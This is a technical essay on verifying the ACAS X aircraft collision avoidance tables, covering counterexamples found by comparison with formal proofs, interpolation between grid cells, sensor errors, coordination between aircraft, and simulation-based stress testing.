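The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at g/4 gains another 33²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 68 ft and then stays at that height. In 20 seconds the intruder descends 500 ft, to 100 ft above the ownship's original height. The separation is now

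100 − 68 = 32 ft

and the NMAC lasts for the entire five seconds.

Two other advisories pass the condition. After "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", the pilot may reduce the climb rate to 25 ft/s, but the ownship is still 275 ft above the intruder when they come within range. After "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more", the ownship ends up descending at least as fast as the intruder and stays at least 391 ft below it.

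Jeannin and colleagues looked for the cause of a similar case. The aircraft are again 4,000 ft apart, but closing at 180 ft/s, with the intruder 1,200 ft above. The ownship is climbing and the intruder descending, both at 3,000 ft/min. The advisory "Do not climb" reduces the miss distance from more than 1,000 ft to 67 ft. After inspecting the table, the team concluded that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing. Such an error can produce this advisory because, at their current vertical speeds, the aircraft would reach the same height after 12 seconds. Levelling off would be right if they met then, but they actually meet after 22 seconds.

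### Silence, and a pilot at his worst

Other counterexamples involve a missing advisory. In one, the aircraft are 150 ft apart horizontally and closing at 20 ft/s, so they will stay within horizontal range for another 32 seconds. The ownship is level, the intruder is 1,000 ft above it and descending at 3,000 ft/min, and the table gives "clear of conflict".

If the system immediately ordered a descent at 1,500 ft/min and the pilot complied at once, the intruder would still be about 152 ft above when it left horizontal range. If the order came one second later and the pilot started a climb at g/3 during that second, the final separation would be only about 82 ft, even though the aircraft had more than half a minute available.

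Some counterexamples depend heavily on what the pilot does before complying. In one, a climbing ownship is 650 ft from an intruder that is 150 ft above and climbing more slowly. About 42 seconds later, they will be 498 ft apart horizontally, barely within the limit. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the ownship passes about 430 ft below the intruder. An NMAC occurs only if the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 during a 3-second delay before complying. The condition correctly rejects the advisory, since the model permits this behaviour, but an engineer would be unlikely to start with this case.

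### A state that later advisories cannot repair

The safeable counterexamples are fewer and more serious. In an example from the 2016 paper by Jeannin and colleagues, the intruder is 1,500 ft away from the ownship and 300 ft above it. The intruder is descending at 3,000 ft/min and the ownship at 2,000 ft/min. The aircraft are closing at only 90 ft/s. They will come within horizontal range in 12.6 seconds and stay there for seven seconds.

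The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The pilot starts to comply after 5 seconds and can follow a second advisory only after 7. Two corrections are then possible, and both fail:

- The strongest descent that ACAS X can order is 2,500 ft/min, which is slower than the intruder's. The intruder is 132 ft above when the aircraft come within range, but only 74 ft above by the end of the seven seconds.
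- A reversal to a climb comes too late. If the pilot accelerates at g/4, the ownship is only 36 ft above the intruder when they come within range.

"Do not descend" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" would both have been safeable. The pilot would have started pulling up two seconds earlier, and the ownship would have been about 142 ft above the intruder instead of 36 ft. Jeannin and colleagues describe the safeable condition as a way to detect points of no return, and in this encounter the choice of first advisory determines the outcome.

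### What the developers did with the results

Jeannin and colleagues passed their counterexamples to the ACAS X developers, who began to improve the system's timing estimation because of the one with a 67 ft miss. The team also turned many of the counterexamples into test encounters for simulations of the full system, and used the safeable ones to build a set of short encounters for robustness tests and tuning.

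The developers had already found the behaviour in the 32 ft example by simulation and were correcting it in a later version. Finding it by both simulation and comparison with the proof is good evidence that it is a real flaw and not a by-product of the proof's assumptions. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes stress testing in simulation as one of several methods for studying NMACs in ACAS X.

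Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) report in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* that the comparison also found hundreds of millions of unsafe states that simulation had missed in early versions of the system, all in straight-line flight. Their group had been the independent verification team for ACAS X since 2013. The first full run took nearly a month to set up and complete, and it returned so many unsafe cases that the team had trouble characterising them.

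They then examined encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X and coordinate their advisories. The older theorem could not cover these encounters because it assumed a steady intruder. The new condition, proved in Coq, uses the highest and lowest altitudes that each aircraft can reach at every moment. A pair of advisories meets the condition if the two altitude ranges stay more than 100 ft apart whenever the aircraft could be within horizontal range.

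Kouskoulas and colleagues applied it to 589,560 states of a prototype and found 29,295 safeable counterexamples, or 5%. They then simulated the complete system on each one. Its advisories led to an NMAC in 3,301 cases, about one in nine, at least if the aircraft otherwise fly straight. The complete system avoided an NMAC in the rest.

All 3,301 had a closing speed between 10 and 200 ft/s. At 100 ft/s, an intruder can take ten seconds to cross the area within 500 ft of the ownship, and an advisory that keeps the aircraft apart at the start of that time may not do so at the end. In one simulated encounter, the ownship was descending at 2,500 ft/min and the intruder at 8,500 ft/min on nearly parallel courses. The system issued advisories for the ownship not to descend and for the intruder to maintain its vertical speed, and the aircraft passed within 16 ft of each other vertically.

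Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the system's assumptions about how long two aircraft can stay close horizontally were wrong. The developers were working on this problem for the final version. The pattern became visible because the check had covered a regular grid of states, and a list of single failures would probably not have revealed it. The pattern also fits two of the earlier examples from run 13, where the closing speeds were 20 and 90 ft/s.

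### Why many counterexamples stay in the table

The developers did not try to remove every counterexample, mainly because ACAS X can often correct a mild first advisory later. When Jeannin and colleagues simulated encounters based on the safe counterexamples, the full system resolved many of them this way.

A second reason is that real aircraft do not always keep their vertical speed. An aircraft that is descending fast may be more likely to level off than to continue. The table accounts for this, while the proof covers only the steady descent. In the 32 ft example, suppose the intruder levels off after 4 seconds, 500 ft above the ownship's original height. An ownship that keeps climbing is then only about 78 ft above the intruder when they come within range, which is an NMAC. After "do not climb", the separation is more than 430 ft. The advisory that causes a collision if the intruder keeps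 descending prevents one if it levels off, so choosing an advisory requires the probability of each case, which the proof does not include.

This defence cannot justify the counterexamples in which an advisory has no apparent benefit, where the vertical speeds it forbids would avoid the NMAC and some of those it allows would not. It also relies on later corrections, and Jeannin and colleagues point out that changes to an advisory are undesirable in operation. A correction can also come too late, as the safeable counterexamples show.

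There is no agreed number of counterexamples that separates an acceptable table from an unacceptable one. According to Kouskoulas and colleagues, ACAS X had no precise requirements, only the informal goal of improving on TCAS in both safety and alerting. Because some counterexamples would remain, the team stopped trying to prove the system safe everywhere and worked instead on proving which regions are safe, finding the dangerous ones, and describing the trade-off the designers had made between safety and fewer alerts.

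## What happens between the entries that were checked?

An aircraft in flight is almost never exactly at a cutpoint, because six of the seven quantities that define an ACAS X state vary continuously and all six would have to match a grid value at the same moment. At any other time, the software interpolates between the corners of a cell. The comparison with the proof did not cover the states in between.

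The grid has about 560 billion cells, each with 64 corners. A cell can be large compared with the dangerous region. For example, two aircraft 20,000 ft apart and closing at 1,000 ft/s are 20 seconds from meeting. They will pass within 500 ft only if their relative motion is within 1.4 degrees of head-on, but the grid's angles are 5 degrees apart. If the motion is 1 degree off, they will pass 349 ft apart. The lookup then gives 80% of the weight to the head-on case and 20% to a case where they would miss by more than 1,700 ft, so the average probably understates the risk.

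### Advisories that are best only in the middle

Interpolation can select an advisory that is best at no corner. Suppose that a cell has only one dimension and that three advisories have these costs:

| Advisory | Left end | Midpoint | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| b | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Advisory c has the lowest cost from 40% to 60% of the way across. Checking only the two ends would test a and b for safety, but not c.

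In the hand-worked collision example, with one step left, the table's advisory is to climb if the ownship is 100 ft above the intruder and to descend if it is 100 ft below. At equal heights, either manoeuvre costs 35 and no advisory costs 50. If the aircraft carried the same table without the row for equal heights, interpolating between the remaining rows would give a cost of (10 + 85)/2 = 47.5 for either manoeuvre and 25 for no advisory. The software would therefore issue no alert at equal heights, where one is most needed, even though both neighbouring entries are alerts.

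Jeannin and colleagues illustrate the effect in two dimensions with an advisory that is best in a zone in the middle of a cell but not at any of its corners. With two or more dimensions, the interpolated costs contain products of the coordinates, so the borders between advisories are curved and one advisory can be best in two separate parts of the same cell.

### When all the corners agree

In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues suggested that if every corner of a cell has the same advisory, it is enough to check that advisory at the corners. The advisory does stay the same throughout the cell, because each action's cost there is a weighted average of its costs at the corners. The weights are products of non-negative factors and sum to one, as Pacheco, Antunes and colleagues (2025) write out in full in *A relax-fix-and-exclude algorithm for an MINLP problem with multilinear interpolations*. If climbing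 has a lower cost than every alternative at all the corners, it therefore also has the lowest cost everywhere inside the cell.

This argument assumes a single interpolation, but ACAS X interpolates two sub-tables in succession. If the horizontal sub-table gives a probability for each possible number of seconds remaining, the final cost is still a weighted average of the corner costs and the argument holds. The argument can fail if the sub-table gives only a single number of seconds. For instance, if neighbouring corners have 20 and 22.5 seconds remaining, a state between them with 21 seconds would use entries that neither corner uses.

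The shape of the unsafe set determines whether the shared advisory is safe throughout the cell. In the earlier worked encounter, a level ownship was told to climb at 25 ft/s with an intruder 4,000 ft ahead, and the climb was safe if the intruder was less than 299 ft above. This limit rises with distance and with the ownship's vertical speed. It falls if the aircraft close faster, if the intruder climbs faster or if the encounter is more nearly head-on. Since each quantity moves the limit in only one direction, the worst state in the cell is always a corner, so checking the corners is enough in this encounter.

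Checking the corners of a cell is not enough for "clear of conflict", because the closed area of unsafe states can fit between them. A similar problem arises with the safeable condition, which can reject a band of heights while accepting the heights above and below.

Suppose a level ownship receives "do not descend". An intruder 5,500 ft ahead is descending at 10,000 ft/min, and the aircraft are closing head-on at 200 ft/s. As in the earlier safeable example, the system can order a climb or descent at 2,500 ft/min after 5 seconds. If the intruder starts less than 4,792 ft above the ownship, a climb takes the ownship over it in time. If it starts more than 5,186 ft above, a descent keeps the ownship below it. Between these heights, the condition rejects the advisory. The nearest grid heights are 4,000 and 8,000 ft, and the advisory passes at both. All the other quantities are at grid values,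 so only the corners at these two heights have any weight.

An intruder descending this fast would be unusual. But a finer grid would not remove the problem, because the rejected band narrows as the distance grows and closes just before 6,500 ft, so part of it will be narrower than the grid spacing however fine the grid is.

### Proving that an unsafe advisory is never chosen

A whole cell is safe if no advisory is both unsafe and lowest in cost at the same point in it. Jeannin and colleagues planned to start with a cautious test that flags a cell if some advisory is unsafe in one part of it and has the lowest cost in some part, even if the two parts do not overlap. They would then sample states in the flagged cells or divide those cells into smaller ones and test again.

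The test has to decide whether an advisory a is best anywhere in a cell. This is the case if some state s satisfies, for every other available advisory b,

Σ over corners s′ of weight(s, s′) × (T(s′, a) − T(s′, b)) ≤ 0

The question is difficult because the weights are products of coordinates. Jeannin and colleagues proposed replacing it with a series of simpler convex optimisation problems. A natural way to do this is to allow any non-negative weights that sum to one. This makes the conditions linear, so a standard solver can check them quickly. The allowed weights cover every real state in the cell, so if the solver finds no solution, the advisory being tested is never best there. For example, if advisory c in the table above had a cost of 6 at both ends instead of 4, no weights would give it the lowest cost, because the costs of a and b always average 5, so at least one of them is 5 or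 less.

If the solver does find a solution, it may not correspond to a real state. Suppose an advisory costs 0 at two opposite corners of a square cell and 10 at the other two, while an alternative costs 3 everywhere. At the centre, the real weights are 1/4 each and the advisory costs 5, so the software does not choose it. But the relaxed problem can put half the weight on each of the zero-cost corners, which still average to the centre, and give the advisory a cost of 0. If the advisory is unsafe only near the centre, the relaxed problem cannot rule out that the software chooses it there.

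Dividing the cell into quarters resolves this. It adds corners at the centre and at the midpoints of the sides, all with a cost of 5. Most of the weight for a state near the centre must now fall on the central corner. If the unsafe area extends no more than 5% of the original cell's width from the centre in each direction, even the relaxed cost there is at least 4.5, which is above 3, so the proof succeeds.

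There are many cells, but checking them all may be feasible. If each cell required solving one linear problem, which took a millisecond, the 480 processor cores used for the 2016 comparison would need about two weeks. Cells where the aircraft always pass more than 500 ft apart horizontally need no calculation. The extra computation from subdividing cells is harder to predict, because halving a cell in all six continuous dimensions produces 64 smaller ones.

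No result of this kind for the full ACAS X table appears to have been published. Jeannin and colleagues said that checking contiguous regions could make their analysis complete, but in 2016 they still listed guarantees for interpolated values as future work. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) checked continuous regions against safe regions with straightened borders, but for a neural network trained on a simplified table. Simulated aircraft are almost always between cutpoints, so simulation tests some of these states, but not all of them.

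Recent work on other controllers shows that proofs over whole cells are practical on a smaller scale. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) checks that an energy-like quantity falls at every step. It divides the state space into boxes and uses an optimiser to find an upper limit on the quantity's change in each box. If every limit is negative, the proof covers the whole region. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) also splits a box into cells, but uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single numbers.

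Neither method deals with interpolated tables, but Pacheco and colleagues' algorithm does. As far as they know, it is the first exact algorithm for optimising over such tables. It solves a relaxed problem over the whole table, then the exact problem in the part that the relaxed solution selects. It excludes that part and repeats both steps until the relaxed problem shows that no better solution remains. In tests on offshore oil production, it found the best solution at least four times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. A safety check could use the same search to look for the state where an unsafe advisory beats its alternatives by the largest amount.

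### Using a safety margin

Another approach is to show that a checked state is safe by a margin wide enough to cover the states around it. This requires a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a quantity can change per unit of change in the state.

In the worked encounter, the cutpoint is at a distance of 4,000 ft and a closing speed of 200 ft/s, with both aircraft level. The region around it extends half a grid step in each direction, which is 250 ft in distance, 5 ft/s in closing speed, about 2 ft/s in each aircraft's vertical speed and 25 ft in height. In the worst combination, these changes reduce the margin by about 106 ft. An intruder 150 ft above the ownship at the cutpoint is 149 ft inside the limit, so the climb is safe throughout the region. An intruder 250 ft above also passes the check at the cutpoint, but its margin of 49 ft is too small to cover the region.

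A margin of this kind shows that the climb is safe nearby, but the proof that the software will choose it there still has to come from the costs at the corners.

Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, use Lipschitz constants while the controller is running. Their controller moves a flap to steady a flexible aircraft wing in turbulence, 1,000 times a second. It stores actions for many states, together with the next state that each action led to in training. In a new state, it averages the actions stored for nearby states. It then bounds how far the next state can be from a stored one:

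deviation ≤ (1 + T × Lₓ) × difference in state + T × Lᵤ × difference in action

Here T is the time step, and Lₓ and Lᵤ are the Lipschitz constants for the state and the action. If the bound is smaller than the distance from the stored next state to the nearest constraint, the new action is safe. If not, the controller falls back on a cautious action or retrains.

The inequality is sound, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of its constants. Kostelac and colleagues estimate Lₓ by changing the state very slightly and measuring the effect. This gives the sensitivity at one point, but a proof needs the largest sensitivity anywhere between the two states. They leave stronger estimates to future work.

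Averaging actions is also riskier than averaging costs. If one stored action steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average steers straight into it. Part of Kostelac and colleagues' safety argument therefore assumes that an intermediate action leads to an intermediate state, but that assumption would not help if the obstacle were in the middle. ACAS X avoids this particular problem because it averages costs and always issues one complete advisory.

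### Tables that feed other tables

Many industrial controllers chain several lookup tables, so that the output of one is an input to the next. A value from any cell of one table may fall into any cell of another, so the number of cases to check is the product of the tables' cell counts. *Fast Automatic Verification of Large-Scale Systems with Lookup Tables* (Aréchiga, Dathathri and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a small component of a production system has more than 10⁵⁰ cases. At 0.01 seconds per case, a machine with a million cores would need about 10³⁴ years to check them all.

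They also point out that the ACAS X approach would be difficult to use here. Someone first has to work out what a table must satisfy for the whole system to be safe, and in a cascade that condition has to be carried back through every table. Their tool, Osiris, starts from the tables instead. It replaces each one with a simpler description that is guaranteed to contain it, called a functional interval:

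A(x) = [f(x) − ε, f(x) + ε]

Here f is a simple function that approximates the table, and the offset ε is large enough for the table's true output, including interpolated values, to lie in the interval for every input x. Osiris works as follows:

1. It fits f to the table's entries by minimising the average squared error. It tries linear functions first, then functions with several linear pieces, then quadratic ones.
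2. It looks for the smallest valid ε, starting from 1. It asks z3, an SMT solver, whether the interval contains the table everywhere. An SMT solver is a program that either finds values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. If z3 finds an exception, Osiris increases ε until there is none. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked.
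3. It replaces all the tables with their intervals and asks z3 for a case that violates the safety property. If there is none, the property also holds for the original tables.
4. If z3 finds a violation, it may exist only because the intervals are too wide. Osiris keeps the three or four nearest entries of each table in each dimension and checks this small system exactly.
5. If this shows no real violation, Osiris tries other candidates and then refines the intervals. It can use more complicated functions, add more pieces, or treat the error of f as a new table and approximate that too.

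The test case was an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. One table, with 21 entries, gives the target distance for the car's speed. A second, with 1,155 entries, gives an acceleration based on the error in distance and the relative speed. A third, with 385 entries, predicts the distance between the cars a moment later. Together they give 21 × 1,155 × 385 = 9,338,175 cases. The property to verify was that the predicted distance is never negative.

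Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial tool, could not handle the system, and z3 alone had not finished after 48 hours. Osiris found a violation in three and a half minutes. In that violation, the cars are about 3 cm apart and closing at 4 m/s, the controller brakes at 2 m/s², and the predicted distance is −0.9 cm. Avoiding a collision from there would require braking at about 256 m/s², or 26 g. In ACAS X terms, this state is unresolvable, so the violation is not evidence of a bad decision by the controller.

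Aréchiga and colleagues then relaxed the property to allow predicted distances down to −1.76 m, and Osiris proved it in 20 minutes. The paper describes the prediction as 0.1 seconds ahead, but the numbers in the counterexample fit 0.01 seconds exactly. At the highest closing speed in the model, 50 m/s, the distance can shrink by only about half a metre in 0.01 seconds, so if that interval is right, the relaxed property holds whatever the controller does. The result therefore shows how fast Osiris handles a cascade that defeated the other tools, but it is weak evidence that the cruise control is safe.

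The intervals in this test were also wide. For the first table, ε was 29.69. At a speed of 31, where the table gives a target distance of 31, the interval runs from about 10 to 70. Intervals this wide would probably be of little use for ACAS X, which chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. If the intervals for several costs overlap, any of those advisories could be the best. Osiris also checks only the controller's outputs at a single moment. Proving that the cars never collide would require a model of how they move over time.

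### Controllers that do not interpolate

Some controllers, such as those using explicit model predictive control, avoid the problem because they store a complete rule for each region of states. Ordinary model predictive control plans the best actions for the next few steps, carries out the first and then plans again. The explicit version does the planning in advance for all states.

If a system's motion follows a linear formula in each part of the state space and its costs have a suitable form, the optimised policy is a list of regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. Wherever both formulas stay the same, the next state depends linearly on the current one. If all the corners of such a region lead into a convex safe set, so does every state between them. The 2015 remark about checking only corners would be correct here, but the ACAS X safe regions are generally not convex.

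The disadvantage is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables and constraints. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems*, He, Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore approximate the optimal policy, then check the approximation's stability and safety with mixed-integer optimisation, which handles both the choice between regions and the linear formulas. They tested the method on cruise control and on an inverted pendulum between elastic walls.

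*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers with an even simpler rule, a single fixed action for each cell. The verifier starts with a box of possible initial states and calculates a larger box that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision. It splits this box along the cell borders, applies each cell's action to the piece inside that cell, and repeats the calculation. It also covers the states that the system passes through between decisions, so a successful check proves safety for every continuous path from the initial box, up to a chosen number of steps. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the proof holds for ever.

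If the check fails, the program ReachECO looks for other actions. It may have to go back several steps, because a car may already be going too fast to stop by the time braking becomes urgent. It then changes the action only in the affected cells. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers this way in three simulated tasks (cruise control, docking and driving).

A table like ACAS X's could use one advisory per cell. This would remove the advisories that appear only in the middle of a cell, but the advisory could then change abruptly at a cell border. The unsafe band between 4,792 and 5,186 ft would remain, so the check would still have to cover every state in the cell.

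## What else does an exhaustive comparison leave open?

Even if somebody proved every cell of the table safe, the proof would cover only an idealised ACAS X that uses nothing but its table and has the exact positions of both aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an omniscient observer.

### Uncertain positions and speeds

Transponders report altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft, as Stroeve, Blom and colleagues describe in *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (2020), and the ownship has to estimate the intruder's vertical speed from a series of such reports. ACAS X therefore does not look up a single state. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, its tracking software produces a belief state, which is a set of possible states with a probability for each. The lookup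 averages each advisory's cost over this set:

chosen advisory = the a that minimises Σ over s of probability(s) × T(s, a)

Here T(s, a) is the interpolated cost. The costs come from an MDP in which the state is always known, so the method treats the uncertainty as if it would disappear after the next step.

Like interpolation, this average can favour an advisory that the table gives in none of the states involved. In the hand-worked example with one step left, suppose the ownship is equally likely to be 100 ft above the intruder or 100 ft below it. The costs average out as they did when the row for equal heights was missing, so the system gives no advisory, although the table's advisory for the true state would certainly prevent a collision. Giving no advisory is the better choice when the true state is unknown, because it leads to a collision with probability 1/4, compared with 3/8 for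 a climb. But the comparison with the proof would count both states as safe, because it assumes that the pilot receives the table's advisory for the true state.

Small sensor errors can also change the outcome of a whole encounter. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve simulates two descending aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa, where only one pilot responds to the advisories. With perfect sensors, ACAS Xa advises this pilot to maintain the descent and, five seconds later, to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. With realistic sensor errors, the second advisory is sometimes to descend faster, which causes a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

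Validation studies have often simulated each encounter without altitude errors and then added a random error to the final miss distance. This shortcut misses any change that altitude errors would cause in the advisories. When Stroeve simulated the errors during the encounter instead, the estimated NMAC probability for ACAS Xa rose by 63% in encounters with turns, 20% in those with changes of vertical speed, and 10% in those with both. For TCAS II, it rose by 5.6% to 8%. Stroeve suspects that the developers tuned ACAS Xa to simulations that used the shortcut.

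When both aircraft flew straight before the advisory, as the proof assumes, both methods gave an NMAC probability of almost zero. Sensor errors therefore seem to matter most in combination with something else that the proof leaves out. Stroeve and colleagues found the same in 10,000 simulations of two level aircraft on a collision course. Sensor errors alone caused no NMACs, but 1.14% of runs ended in one when pilots also varied in their reactions and had only an 80% chance of following each advisory.

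A formal remedy is to accept an advisory only if it is safe in every state that fits the measurements. In the earlier worked encounter, a climb was safe if the intruder was less than 299 ft above the ownship. Stroeve puts the standard deviation of the two aircraft's combined altitude error at 76 ft. A margin of three standard deviations lowers the limit to 71 ft, before any allowance for errors in speed or distance. If the errors follow a bell curve, this margin is still too small in about one in 740 encounters at the 71 ft limit, so the guarantee is no longer absolute.

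*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) offers a way to recover some of the lost room. In one of its models, an unknown height lies between two bounds, and the controller may choose only velocities that are safe for every height between them. As measurements accumulate, the bounds tighten and more velocities become available, with no new proof needed. But its version of the ACAS X problem is much easier than the real one. The standard deviation of its altitude error is 20 m, or 4% of the required separation of 500 m, whereas an error of 76 ft is 76% of a separation of 100 ft. Repeated measurements also cannot remove a constant error in an altimeter.

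### The software around the table

The table is only one part of ACAS Xa. Stroeve counts 362 algorithms on 489 pages in the system's standard, in addition to 80 MB of table data. Jeannin and colleagues left out the online scores, partly because including them would have made the comparison several orders of magnitude larger.

These scores can overrule an advisory that passed the check. If both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message. The other system then adds a large penalty to every advisory that conflicts with the message, as Katz and colleagues explain. In an earlier example with a slow pilot and an intruder 50 ft above, only a descent was provably safe. If the intruder chooses first and descends, it sends "do not descend", which rules out that descent. A climb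 may now be safe because the intruder is moving away below, but the theorem doesn't establish this because it assumes a steady intruder.

Coordination can also make a late response worse than none. In one of Stroeve's simulations, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and turning. They pass 659 ft apart vertically if both pilots respond normally, and 450 ft apart if one ignores the system. If that pilot responds slowly instead, the system reverses the advisory just as the pilot starts to comply, and the aircraft have a near mid-air collision.

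A check of two-aircraft states cannot cover how ACAS X chooses between advisories when there are several intruders. The system looks up the costs for each intruder separately, takes the highest cost for each option, including giving no advisory, and picks the option whose highest cost is lowest. Suppose that in the hand-worked example, with one step left, one intruder is 100 ft above the ownship and another is 100 ft below. Climbing and descending each have a highest cost of 85, while giving no advisory has a highest cost of 25. The system therefore gives no advisory, although either intruder alone would trigger one.

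*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports a failure of this kind in run 13, the version checked against the proof. Three aircraft were converging, and each pair exchanged coordination messages. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others climb or descend around it. Here all three received conflicting messages, so their pilots all got the same multi-aircraft advisory and the aircraft did not separate vertically. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

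Jeannin and colleagues partly closed this gap by testing many of their counterexamples in the full system, but those tests covered only states that had failed the check. To find states where the table is right but an online score makes the result wrong, engineers would also have to run the system on states that passed.

### What a failed check means

A state can fail the proved condition without being dangerous, although every state that passes is safe in the model. The earlier case of an intruder exactly above the edge of the puck and flying away is an example. The comparison includes such states because one of the grid's distances is exactly 500 ft, and every intruder moving away at that distance is on the edge. Jeannin and colleagues also expected false alarms from the condition for "clear of conflict", which must allow for the worst a pilot might do.

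An over-strict condition can turn a safe choice by the table into a counterexample. It can also reject a safe alternative to a bad choice, so that the bad choice counts as unresolvable. Even within the model, the number of counterexamples can therefore be higher or lower than the number of avoidable mistakes.

The best remedy is to give each counterexample a flight path that leads to a near mid-air collision. Jeannin and colleagues did this for the cases they plotted by choosing an acceleration during the pilot's delay and a vertical speed afterwards that together produce one. A short program can confirm the path, and engineers can give lower priority to failed states for which they find no such path.

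### Trust in the comparison program

The theorem concerns a formula over real numbers, but the comparison ran an unverified Julia program that uses floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Rounding errors this small matter only for states exactly on a border, but the grid contains some. If an intruder 500 ft away is moving off at an angle θ, the reduction to a head-on encounter gives a distance of 500 cos θ and a puck radius of √(500² − 500² sin² θ). These are equal, but their computed values may differ in the last digit, which can decide whether the advisory passes. Rounding every result towards the unsafe side, much as Kohlen and colleagues do in their verified solver, would prevent a false pass.

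A mistake in copying the formula into code could do more harm. The 2016 paper by Jeannin and colleagues prints an expression for the ownship's height when a second advisory takes effect. This expression multiplies the time by the target speed, but the paper's equation of motion uses the current speed. For a level ownship with an advisory to climb at 25 ft/s and a second advisory after 2 seconds, the printed expression gives 66 ft and the equation of motion gives 16 ft. This may be a misprint that never reached the program, but the safety theorem for safeable advisories would not expose such an error, because it depends only on the part of the condition that covers the time before the second advisory.

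Writing a second program is an easy safeguard. Prebet and Platzer point out that the intent of the implicit formula is clear, which makes it a good reference. A program that follows the nominal trajectory in small time steps, run on a few million random states, should agree with the explicit formula everywhere except very near the border. Generating the comparison program from the proved formula would avoid the copying.

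### New versions and extra dimensions

The published counts are for run 13. The 2018 standard contains a later version, V15R4, which needs a new comparison with the same safe regions. Katz and colleagues report that tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between evaluation and adjustment. At eight days each, about 57 comparisons would have fitted into that time.

Outsiders with the tables could repeat the comparison for the current version. Checking the optimisation itself would require a description of the MDP and its costs, which Stroeve notes the standard does not provide.

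Adding inputs increases computing time much more than changing versions does. The 2016 run took eight days, which works out to roughly 940,000 combinations a second. With one more variable of 25 values, the run would take 200 days, and with two it would take nearly 14 years. These figures assume that the eight days covered one pass through the grid. If they covered all 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot, one pass took half a day, and an extra variable would raise that to 12.5 days.

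An exhaustive comparison would take too long with a second intruder. Adding that intruder's distance, relative speed, direction of motion, height and vertical speed would multiply the number of states by about 786 million, so a comparison that takes eight days would take 17 million years. Belief states cannot all be listed, because their probabilities vary continuously.

Only quantities that affect the system's decision enlarge the comparison in this way. The intruder's acceleration, which Cleaveland and colleagues added to the model, made the proof harder but added no states to the grid, because the table does not use it. It is therefore better to handle an unknown in the proof than in the comparison where possible.

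### What simulation covers

Simulation can include the sensors, the online scores, the coordination and the pilots, because it runs the complete system on one encounter at a time. The encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near each other. Katz and colleagues describe models based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One network of probabilities generates the initial positions and speeds, and a second generates the changes from one moment to the next.

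The comparison with the proof cannot estimate how often NMACs or alerts occur, since its counts are not probabilities. Monte Carlo simulation estimates these rates by drawing many random encounters and counting the events in them. In the largest set of FAA results that *Adaptive Stress Testing* cites, with about 75 million encounters, the NMAC probability was 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ with TCAS and 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS Xa, a reduction of 17%. In a smaller set with a much higher collision risk, the reduction was 54%. In another set, ACAS Xa gave 52% fewer alerts.

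If every encounter counts equally, the random error in the 75-million result is only about 0.6%. Stroeve's estimates for manoeuvring aircraft changed by far more, 10% to 63%, depending on the treatment of altimeter errors. More runs would not correct an unrealistic model, but they are necessary for very rare events. Katz and colleagues say that to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹, engineers must simulate billions of encounters, or deliberately generate dangerous ones and then correct for the bias.

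Even 75 million encounters leave most of the grid untested. If each lasts 50 seconds, they pass through fewer than 4 billion states, or 0.6% of the number in the comparison, and many of those will be near one another. They can easily miss a dangerous state that the encounter model rarely generates. The proof covers every flight path in its own model, however unlikely, but that model includes only two aircraft, assumes perfect sensors and leaves out online scores.

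Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains how the method handles a simulator with many complicated parts. The search controls only the seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates its random events. At each step, more probable events earn a higher reward. At the end, the search receives a bonus for an NMAC or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Over many attempts, the search learns to favour likely paths to an NMAC.

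On run 13, the search found near mid-air collisions (NMACs) from 18 of 100 two-aircraft starting positions and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. The starting positions were already likely to lead to an NMAC, so these figures are not failure rates. With the same computing time, ordinary random sampling from two-aircraft positions found none. The tests used noiseless sensors and fixed pilot delays. An NMAC may still be possible even if a search finds none.

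In some of the NMACs, the pilot first manoeuvred against the advisory, as in the proof's worst case. ACAS X resolved most such encounters, and the exceptions usually involved a very aggressive manoeuvre. This is a reason to give less weight to counterexamples that appear only when the pilot is allowed to accelerate at g/2 in the wrong direction.

The method can also compare two systems in identical encounters. Among 27,000 paths, it found 28 that led to an NMAC with run 15 of ACAS X but not with TCAS. A search of the same size found 39 that led to an NMAC with TCAS but not with run 15. In some of the 28, ACAS X alerted later than TCAS, a tendency that reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

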